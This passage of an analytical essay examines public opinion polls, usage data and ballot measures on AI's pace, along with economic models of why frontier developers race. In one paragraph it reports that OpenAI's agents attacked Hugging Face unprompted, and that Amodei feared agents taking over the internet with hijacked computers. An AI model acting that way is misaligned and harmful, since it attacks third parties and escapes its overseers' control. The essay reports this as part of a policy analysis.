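The result fits the other surveys, but it is weak evidence about frontier developers. The list includes artists, scholars and political advisers, and only 31 percent of the people on it worked in industry. Leaders also choose their words carefully in magazine interviews. Moreira and colleagues suggest that the calls for regulation seem intended to distract from an interest in making money, but interviews can't show whether those calls are sincere.

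No one appears to have published a representative survey of staff and executives at the frontier developers, though one would not be hard to design. Researchers would draw a random sample from the staff lists of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which would require the companies' cooperation. An outside organization would collect the answers and keep them anonymous, because employees may own company shares and may worry about their jobs. With 400 answers from a company, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points if most of the people selected took part.

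The staff would first answer the pollsters' usual question about whether AI is developing too fast, then two questions on the earlier 0-to-10 scale.

1. What speed would you choose for the whole industry, including your own company, if a rule could hold everyone to it?
2. What speed would you choose for your own company if its rivals carried on as they are?

A sample of the public would answer the first question in the same week, and the difference between its median answer and the staff's would show the gap in aims. If the staff's median answers were 5 to the first question and 8 to the second, the difference of 3 would measure how far the race pushes them beyond the speed they would like.

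Researchers should report executives' answers separately from those of other staff, because one chief executive's answer would make no visible difference to an average over 5,000 employees. Only a few dozen people run these companies, so researchers could approach all of them, but anonymity would be difficult to guarantee. Researchers would also have to check the executives' answers, like their public statements, against what each company lobbies for and gives up.

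## How well do polls, usage and votes show what people want?

What the public says about AI needs checking as much as what executives say. People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up. They give up more when they stop using a chatbot, or vote against a data center that would have brought jobs and tax revenue to their town. Both sides of the debate therefore cite usage or votes, though neither is as good a guide to the pace people want as it seems. Defenders of the present pace point to the millions who have taken up AI, and critics point to the towns that voted against data centers in November 2026.

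### Answers without a settled opinion

Many people have thought little about AI before a pollster contacts them. The Future of Life Institute described Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep," because most respondents claimed a basic understanding or working knowledge and few claimed more. People without a view often answer anyway with whatever comes to mind, and might answer differently a month later.

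The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,241 adults who answered in February or March 2026 and again in June or July, so it can be used to measure how much people's answers drift. The correlation between their first and second answers about AI's expected effect on the United States was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that first answers did not help predict second answers. The correlation was 0.66 for a factual question about how often people had used AI in the past month. Opinions about AI's effect were therefore about as steady as people's reports of their own AI use.

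Such drift has little effect on a national percentage, because people who move one way offset those who move the other. In the first round, 42 percent expected AI to be bad for the country, and in the second, 39 percent did. Question wording can distort the percentage more, because it can push everyone who is unsure in the same direction. Annenberg did not ask about pace. Answers about pace may be less steady because the subject is more abstract.

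People also have different things in mind when they answer. In October 2025, for *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults whether they agreed with a statement used by Ipsos, that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20 percent disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only AI's effects on individuals, 62 percent agreed and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent who had also considered its effects on society, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed. Some of this second group may have mentioned jobs or privacy to justify a dislike they already had. Still, when a poll asks whether AI is moving too fast, some people may picture a phone that keeps changing and others an economy without jobs, and the percentages don't separate the two groups.

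### Wording and sponsors

People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, partly because agreeing is polite and quick. In 2025, Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI for ten years. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, opposed the plan, and its *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* reports that more than four in five voters agreed with a statement against it. The statement opened with the point that advances in AI are exciting but bring risks, and ended with the line that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade," which is hard to disagree with without seeming to want states to be helpless.

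The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that has also warned against overriding state laws, asked a plainer question. Its *Americans oppose the AI regulation moratorium by a 3 to 1 margin* reports that 55 percent of 763 voters opposed the plan, 18 percent supported it and 27 percent were unsure. Among those with an opinion, 75 percent were opposed, not far below Common Sense Media's figure. The loaded statement was misleading mainly because it hid the quarter of voters who had no view.

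Agreement bias can also favor the industry, as it probably does with the Ipsos statement about benefits. Researchers can reduce it by reversing some statements. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used agree-or-disagree statements about slowing AI and reversed one of them, so that the answers of people who agreed with everything would partly cancel out.

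Forcing people to pick a side can make it look as if more of them have an opinion, even when it doesn't change the balance between the sides. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans opposed such projects in March 2026 and about a quarter favored them. In an Annenberg survey from around the same time, only 49 percent opposed new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported them, but 30 percent answered "neither," an option Gallup didn't offer. Among those who took a side, 49 out of 70, or 70 percent, were opposed, almost the same share as in Gallup's poll.

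Sponsors influence published poll results by choosing the questions and deciding which results to release. Before a 2026 congressional primary in New York, two rival campaign groups concerned with AI policy each gave the news site Transformer a poll of the race. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that the results differed starkly, and that only the poll from the group backing candidate Alex Bores showed him ahead. An election eventually shows which candidate poll was more accurate, but polls about pausing AI will probably never be checked against a vote.

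Pollsters can measure the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to different people in the same survey. YouGov did this in April 2023 with a proposal for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58 percent without any context, 61 percent when the question mentioned the pause's supporters, and 60 percent when it mentioned supporters and opponents. The Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, compares these results with a later survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, which wrote that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed the pause letter. Support in that survey was 51 percent. The change of wording may have contributed to the lower support, but the two organizations also used different samples. In an earlier experiment, GovAI, a research center on AI governance, found that people gave much the same answers about the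 need for careful management whether the question mentioned AI, robots or both.

These experiments suggest that small edits matter little. Polls differ more when they change what people can choose or what each choice would cost.

### What slowing down would cost

Axios' *Americans to business* describes a 2025 Axios Harris poll that offered only two options. Seventy-seven percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 percent wanted companies to move quickly, even if that meant making mistakes. A majority of every generation chose the slow option, from 63 percent of millennials to 91 percent of baby boomers.

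This question is useful because each answer has a drawback. But it had no suitable option for people who thought companies could be both quick and careful, or for people who were happy with the present pace. Fox News has asked voters questions both with and without a middle option. In December 2025, Balara reported the result of a choice between caution and staying ahead of China. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, gives the result of a January 2026 question that included a middle option.

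| Poll | Options | Slower or more careful | About right | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Slow and right, or fast with mistakes | 77% | – | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful, or rapid to stay ahead of China | about 80% | – | about 20% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | Too quickly, right pace or too slowly | 59% | 33% | 6% |

If the two groups of Fox respondents had similar views, roughly 20 percent of voters prefer a careful approach but don't think AI is moving too fast. They may believe developers are already careful enough. The 77 percent in the Axios Harris poll is therefore not a reliable measure of how many people want AI to slow down. The figure from questions with a middle option, a little under two-thirds, is a better estimate.

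Mentioning China changes some minds, though apparently not most. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people which AI policies they preferred, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent. A fairer test would also have reminded people of the dangers of developing AI quickly.

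Change Research, a polling firm, asked voters to weigh stricter AI rules against the risk that the United States would lose its lead to China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules. The firm got a similar result in 2025, when most voters also wanted to keep the lead. Voters seem to care about the competition, but more about safety.

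However, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that only 12 percent of adults thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36 percent thought China was more advanced and 33 percent weren't sure. Someone who believes China is already ahead may see little harm in "ceding the lead." In the same survey, 43 percent considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important and 34 percent somewhat important, so many people care about it, but perhaps not strongly.

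Pollsters have paid less attention to the cures that could be lost if AI slows down. The "breakthroughs" in the Axios Harris question could mean a cancer drug or a better phone. Lost cures may be the drawback most likely to change people's minds, because medicine was the only one of 13 areas in which more of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to do good (57 percent) than harm (16 percent).

Support for a proposal can fall sharply when people are told of a specific drawback. Draeger describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent of people supported a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. The Future of Life Institute reported 64 percent support for a pause on advanced AI, which would fall to about 40 percent if a small drawback reduced it in the same proportion as the $5 increase. Nobody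 knows whether it would, because people may care more about an extra $5 a month than about a delay to a treatment they might never need.

### How much does AI matter to voters?

Two people who answer "too fast" count equally in a poll, even if one has joined a protest and the other will soon forget the question. Politicians care how strongly people hold their views. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* reports that Americans are willing to vote against candidates because of the candidates' positions on AI. The institute says it worded its questions as neutrally as possible despite its own views.

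But people can easily say this when AI is the only issue in front of them. In an election they also have to consider prices, health care and which party they usually support, so a voter who might reject a candidate over AI if everything else were equal may never face that choice. Researchers could test how much AI affects votes by showing people pairs of invented candidates with randomly assigned positions on AI, taxes and health care. If switching a candidate's position on AI changed 3 percent of choices and switching the position on taxes changed 15 percent, AI would be a minor issue for most voters, even if many of them thought it was moving too fast.

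It is hard to tell from an election result how much any one issue mattered. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers a central part of his Senate campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers." He won, but he might have won without mentioning them.

### If AI is too fast, why do people use it?

People who doubt the polls can point to Americans' growing use of AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026. On this view, people who choose to use AI have accepted its pace, whatever they tell pollsters. Economists call a preference inferred from behavior a *revealed preference*, and many trust it more than what people say because acting usually means giving something up.

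Yet some chatbot users were among the 63 percent who said in the same survey that AI was advancing too quickly. One explanation is that they don't mean what they say, and another is that each person decides only whether to use AI themselves, while the pace depends on everyone. A driver can do 80 on a road where everyone does 80 and still vote for a limit of 60, because slowing down alone would only mean arriving later and holding up the cars behind.

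*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference in dollars, in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would want to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much users would want if all the other participating students at their university had also been asked to quit for money. Finally, they asked how users would value having the accounts of all participating students, including their own, deactivated at once.

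The students had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers told them that a computer might later make them a randomly chosen offer, but only if their answers implied that they would accept it. A student who would have accepted $40 but asked for $100 could miss an offer of $60.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| I quit and others carry on | Want $55 | Want $47 |
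| I quit and others are asked to quit too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participants quit, including me | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These answers are consistent. Let 0 stand for how well off a student would be if nobody on campus used TikTok. The average user would pay $24 to get there, so using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. Quitting alone would make that user another $55 worse off:

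value of quitting alone = −24 − 55 = −$79.

The average user therefore stays on TikTok, because −$24 is better than −$79, but would prefer $0 to both. A researcher who saw only the first row of the table would conclude that TikTok makes its average user $55 better off. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they wish did not exist.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83 percent would pay something for a campus-wide deactivation. Users most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. Only 5 percent of students would have preferred a world without map apps, so the students did not simply dislike technology.

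The same could be true of AI. An illustrator whose rivals deliver in an afternoon may pay for an image generator and still wish it had arrived ten years later. Thirty-eight percent of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, where an employer or a faster colleague may leave them little choice. Bursztyn and colleagues also found, in a hypothetical survey, that many consumers would like companies to release new versions of some products less often. This finding is more directly about pace than the students' answers about TikTok.

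### Where AI differs from social media

Chatbots are often useful whether or not anyone else has one. In this respect they are more like map apps than TikTok, and Bursztyn and colleagues found no trap in map apps. The most common use in Gottfried's survey was searching for information, which 42 percent of adults did with a chatbot. Someone who uses a chatbot to understand a lease may be glad to have it. AI probably traps some users and not others, but no one seems to have measured how many.

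The experiment was also about whether a product should exist, but most people who complain about AI's pace don't want to get rid of AI. A user could value today's chatbot at $50 a month and still want the next one delayed by a year, so their use of today's chatbot tells us little about how soon they want the next. Customers also can't choose a slower AI industry, because no company sells one.

People also cannot escape all of AI's effects by refusing to use it. A student who leaves TikTok mainly misses out on what friends are doing there, but a bookkeeper who never opens a chatbot can still lose her job to one, and a catastrophic accident could harm people who had never heard of the model involved. One person's decision to stop using AI does almost nothing to prevent such harms. Usage would therefore be poor evidence of how fast people want AI to be deployed, even if nobody were trapped into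 using it.

Researchers could repeat part of the experiment with chatbots. They might ask students how much they would want to be paid to give up chatbots for a term while their classmates kept using them, and then how much they would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone on the course to give them up. Researchers couldn't do the same for the pace of development, because they can't delay the next model. Students are also an unusual group, and older people might answer differently even about social media.

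Usage shows that many people find current AI worth their time, and sometimes their money. This is good evidence against the idea that the public wants no AI at all. Usage figures can also help developers see which uses people value, though some overstate demand. For example, sixty percent of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, but many of them never asked for one.

### Data centers on the ballot

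Voting avoids some of the weaknesses of usage, because a vote can bind everyone at once. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on November 3, 2026. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters opposed data centers in all but one. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, where towns such as Granville and Piqua banned data centers outright and others, including Defiance, banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77 percent of voters rejected data center development.

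These voters were willing to give up the jobs and property tax revenue that data centers can bring. But they were not a representative sample of the country, since more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which people tend to organize where opposition is already strong. Opposition does extend beyond those towns. In a Bowling Green State University poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

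The bigger problem is that residents have many reasons to oppose a data center that are unrelated to the pace of AI. Half of the opponents in Gallup's follow-up survey mentioned data centers' use of resources, and 18 percent each mentioned water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and about as many mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining opposition came from worries about AI itself. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* likewise found that opponents most often used the words "water," "resources" and "environment."

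Electricity bills also came up during campaigns. Mahoney quotes Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, who said that residents almost always raised utility bills and data centers when he knocked on their doors. In Texas, the argument was partly about public money. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, had called for ending a sales tax exemption for data centers that may cost the state $3.3 billion. If companies paid their taxes and supplied their own power and water, some of this opposition would disappear even if AI did not slow down.

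Annenberg's surveys suggest that dislike of AI is not the main reason people oppose data centers. In June and July 2026, 54 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. Yet the two groups opposed data centers at similar rates, 64 percent of non-users and 60 percent of the heaviest users. Opposition to data centers also rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months, while views of AI's effect on the country barely changed.

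A local vote on a data center is an imprecise way to influence the pace of AI. A resident of Granville might want AI to advance as fast as possible but vote against a data center because they want it built somewhere else. Another might want AI to slow down but vote for the data center because the company would otherwise build in the next county, which would then get the tax revenue. Data centers also run streaming services and social media. But if enough towns refuse them, a shortage of computing power could slow AI down. That would bring its pace closer to what the polls suggest people want, even if most of the voters were concerned about their water.

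### Better evidence

A more convincing survey would use a probability sample of, say, 2,000 adults. It would describe a rule requiring every American developer to wait an extra year before releasing each more capable model, to allow more time for safety tests. A random half of the sample would also read that the rule would probably delay some medical treatments. In a separate random split, half would read that Chinese developers had agreed to the same rule and half that they had refused. Everyone would then say whether they supported the rule, opposed it or weren't sure.

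The researchers could estimate how much each drawback mattered, because chance alone would decide who read which version. A comparison of two groups of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. That is small enough to detect a 14-point shift like the one in the New Majority Project's poll, but not a three-point difference like the one between YouGov's versions.

The researchers would then randomly choose part of the sample to spend a weekend questioning specialists who disagree about AI, as participants in deliberative forums do. The whole sample would answer again afterward. If only those who took part had changed their minds, the discussion, rather than something in the news, would be the likely reason. The researchers would survey everyone again six months later to see whether the new views had lasted. Change Research has stated a cost and Annenberg has surveyed the same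 people more than once, but neither has combined the two with deliberation.

Suppose 64 percent supported the rule at first, and 55 percent still did after learning about the delayed treatments, hearing from both sides and having six months to reconsider. Developers could hardly attribute that support to a leading question. If support fell to 30 percent instead, it would show that many of the people who now say AI is moving too fast want its benefits more than the delay.

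## Why do developers move faster than many of them say is wise?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help create ways of slowing AI down. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the idea. Anthropic and OpenAI still released stronger models in November. The companies may be moving fast because their rivals would otherwise overtake them, or because they keep much of the gain from speed while other people bear most of the harm. Their leaders may also not mean what they say. Competition can make developers move faster than the public wants even if both want the same thing, but the other two explanations imply that they want different things.

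### What the developers asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees asked only that the government back international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. They turned to the government because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. As Stan points out, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who thinks the present speed is right could have signed the letter as a precaution.

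In September, Amodei gave two reasons why he had come to want an actual slowdown. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

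Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not limit its speed. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training," and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable."

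Other leaders were vaguer. Altman had already told reporters in July that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the employees' letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported Amodei's essay. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, did too. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk's endorsement was "Dario is right" and that Altman told his employees OpenAI was considering slowing down.

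None of them said how fast they wanted to go. A leader who wanted 8 instead of 9 on the earlier scale from 0 to 10 could have endorsed all of this, and so could one who wanted 3.

### Racing against their own wishes

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two companies each choose between going slow and speeding up. The table shows how each company rates its own outcome, with the first company's score first.

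| What the companies do | Reluctant racers | Enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slow | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| The first speeds up alone | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both speed up | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

If its rival goes slow, a reluctant racer scores 3 by going slow too and 4 by speeding up, because it wins the market. If its rival speeds up, it scores 1 by going slow and 2 by speeding up. Speeding up is better in both cases, so both companies do it and score 2. A rule that slowed them both would raise each company's score to 3.

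Whatever the rival does, enthusiasts also do better by speeding up. They score 4 instead of 2 if the rival slows down, and 3 instead of 1 if it speeds up. An outside observer would therefore see the same behavior. But enthusiasts like the result, and a rule that slowed both of them would lower each one's score by a point.

Real companies make this choice again with every model, so those that don't want to race have a way to stop. Each can go slow for as long as the other does, and speed up permanently if the other cheats. A company that cheats gains one point in the first round (4 instead of 3) and loses one in every later round (2 instead of 3). It therefore does better by going slow if it values each round at least 50% as much as the one before. If the rival takes two rounds to notice cheating, that minimum rises to about 71%.

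Companies could slow down without a law if they could watch each other closely and expected to be competing for years. But a company that expects someone to win the race permanently within a year or two has little reason to care about competition after that. Many people in the industry seem to expect something like that. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and added that nobody was willing to stop alone.

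The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, partly agreed. He signed the letter but wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved. Amodei answers that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. That is a fair reason not to sign a pact, but it doesn't explain why a company couldn't slow down somewhat by itself.

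### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

A race can also affect how careful companies are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

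A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/μ, where capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than letting a rival win, so the cut gains it *xse*/μ. But the cut also adds *x* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which costs it *x*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

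*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because a team gains little by skimping on precautions when teams differ greatly in skill. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability or everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

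| Chance of disaster | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

It is dangerous for teams to know how capable they and their rivals are, because they can then see when a risk might help them win. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to drop its precautions. If enmity between teams fell from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster with five teams that know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals' would fall from 60 to 20 percent.

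Frontier developers know a lot about one another because they publish their scores at each launch. In Armstrong's model, this openness makes the race more dangerous. But companies that want to slow down together need to know whether the others are keeping their word. Armstrong's model leaves out this need because its teams choose only once and can't make their restraint depend on a rival's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarizes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

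The older model also explains carelessness better than pace, because its teams choose how many precautions to take rather than how fast to move, and the race ends with a single AI. Still, skipping six months of tests is one of the simplest ways for a company to release an AI model six months earlier.

### Gains for the company, harm for everyone else

A company might go too fast even if it had no rivals. Suppose releasing a model six months early would earn it an extra $10 billion and give its customers another $5 billion in value beyond what they pay. Less testing adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, which is more than the combined gain of $15 billion. But the company can lose at most the $500 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion, and it still comes out ahead on average by releasing early.

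| Expected result of an early release | Company | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $10 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Harm | $5 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Gain minus harm | +$5 billion | −$10 billion | −$5 billion |

The company releases the model even though society would do better to wait. Its directors may agree with the public about how likely an accident is and how terrible it would be, but most of the harm would fall on other people. The company's aims therefore differ from the public's, because it would choose the early release even if a rule could make every developer wait.

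Externalities can also make a company too slow. If the early release earned it only $4 billion but gave patients $25 billion worth of better health, the company would wait, because its share of the expected harm is $5 billion. Releasing early would still make society $9 billion better off.

Extinction is a different case, since executives would die along with everyone else. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, offers a way to think about how much of that risk people should accept in return for growth. Suppose that using advanced AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* and carries a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. People should go on using it as long as

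δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*,

where *c* is a person's yearly consumption and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by that consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6.

Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate. If the risk is 1 percent a year, using AI costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption (1 × 6) and gains 10 percent, so people should go ahead. If the risk is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and they should stop immediately. Jones made up both risks for illustration, but both are well within the range of serious opinion.

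Even at 1 percent, people should eventually stop, because another year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption as they grow richer. They should stop when this relative value, *v*, reaches *g*/δ = 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
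|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Two people who agree about everything AI will do could therefore disagree about whether to go on. They could also disagree because they expect different shares of the gains. Jones assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. But suppose that, at a risk of 2 percent, a shareholder's consumption would grow by 20 percent a year and a bookkeeper's by 5 percent. With *v* = 6 for both, the shareholder should want to continue (20/2 = 10, which is more than 6) and the bookkeeper should want to stop (5/2 = 2.5, which is less than 6).

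But Jones finds that rich people should be less willing to risk extinction for economic growth. With γ = 2, *v* is 69 for someone who consumes ten times the American average, so that person would need growth of more than 69 percent a year to accept a 1 percent risk of extinction. If wealthy executives resemble the people in this model, a love of money doesn't explain why they would take the risk. They would have to believe that the risk is much smaller, or want something that money doesn't buy, such as being first or living longer.

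Longer life makes a large difference in a second model, in which the risk of extinction comes all at once. With γ = 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year. Infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1 percent, because people soon have nearly everything they could want. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the limit for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units," since both affect how long people live.

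Amodei's argument from cures is a much better reason to take risks than the argument from growth. It is still a weak reason to hurry if waiting would reduce the risk, a possibility Jones leaves out. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse and would accept less risk.

### When there is no going back

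The case for waiting is strongest when people expect to learn more and can't undo a mistake. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry decides when to switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it by then won't be able to switch back.

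In their main example, people start out believing there is a 20 percent chance of such a disaster. If it is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology can't escape it. An industry that adopts at once therefore starts with a 0.5 percent chance per year of getting stuck (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5). As years pass without a disaster, the 20 percent gradually falls, reaching about 8 percent after 20 years, and more industries should adopt.

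With these numbers, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, which is one reason to adopt it more slowly. Another is that a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

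In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they count only their own losses. In one version, a disaster does damage worth four times an industry's output, but the firm loses only twice that output. Firms can also adopt the technology in the wrong order across industries. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

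The figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on the assumption that people learn about the danger just by waiting. Altman argues that society learns about AI by living with it. If he is right, people would learn less under very slow adoption, and it might be better to try AI early in a few industries where mistakes can be undone. Acemoglu and Lensman leave such experiments for later work. Their model covers deployment, so it doesn't directly show how fast companies should train new AI systems.

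### How much of the speed comes from the race?

Races and externalities can both lead developers to move faster, and Gan tries to separate their effects. His model has three companies that divide their computing power between serving customers, researching safety and making AI more capable. It covers the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field.

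When the three companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that is best for all three together, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. Companies that race go faster mainly because each wants to arrive first and win the commercial prize, and because each ignores the damage a catastrophe would do to its rivals.

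Removing the prize eliminates more than 90 percent of the gap in risk if Gan does it first and less if he does it second, with an average of 65 percent over both orders. In a milder scenario, where racing at full speed brings a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the average is 44 percent. The race is therefore a large part of the problem in this model, but its share depends on how dangerous racing is assumed to be and how the share is calculated.

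Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, and set the strength of competition so that companies in the model would choose to race at that speed. The figures are therefore not forecasts. We can use the model to study what would explain such a race, but not to find out whether real companies are in one.

Together, the companies would choose to take 69 months, but they actually take 18. This gap between what they would choose together and what they do is like the gap between 5 and 9 on the earlier scale. Gan leaves out both the harm to the public and the benefits to customers. If the harm is larger than the benefits, the public would want the companies to take even longer than 69 months, and the companies and the public would also have different aims.

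A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all companies would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, but Gan expects little from it too, because it provides for safety audits without limiting speed. Each company would still gain as much as before by going faster.

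### Do the leaders mean it?

One possible explanation is that the leaders don't really want to slow down. They risk little by calling for caution, and it may improve their reputation with regulators, employees and worried customers. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," says Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. He thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed.

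Each explanation predicts something different about what companies would do in other circumstances.

| Explanation | With no close rival, the company would | Toward a rule that slows everyone, it would be | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Slow down | Supportive | Outcomes |
| Externalities | Keep its speed | Opposed, unless it had to pay for the harm | Aims |
| Insincere statements | Keep its speed | Supportive in general, opposed to the details | Aims |

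Every frontier developer has recently had a close rival. Most of the evidence about rules concerns lobbying and legislation, including the speed limits that Amodei proposed in November, but companies have also had several chances to give something up when no law required it.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

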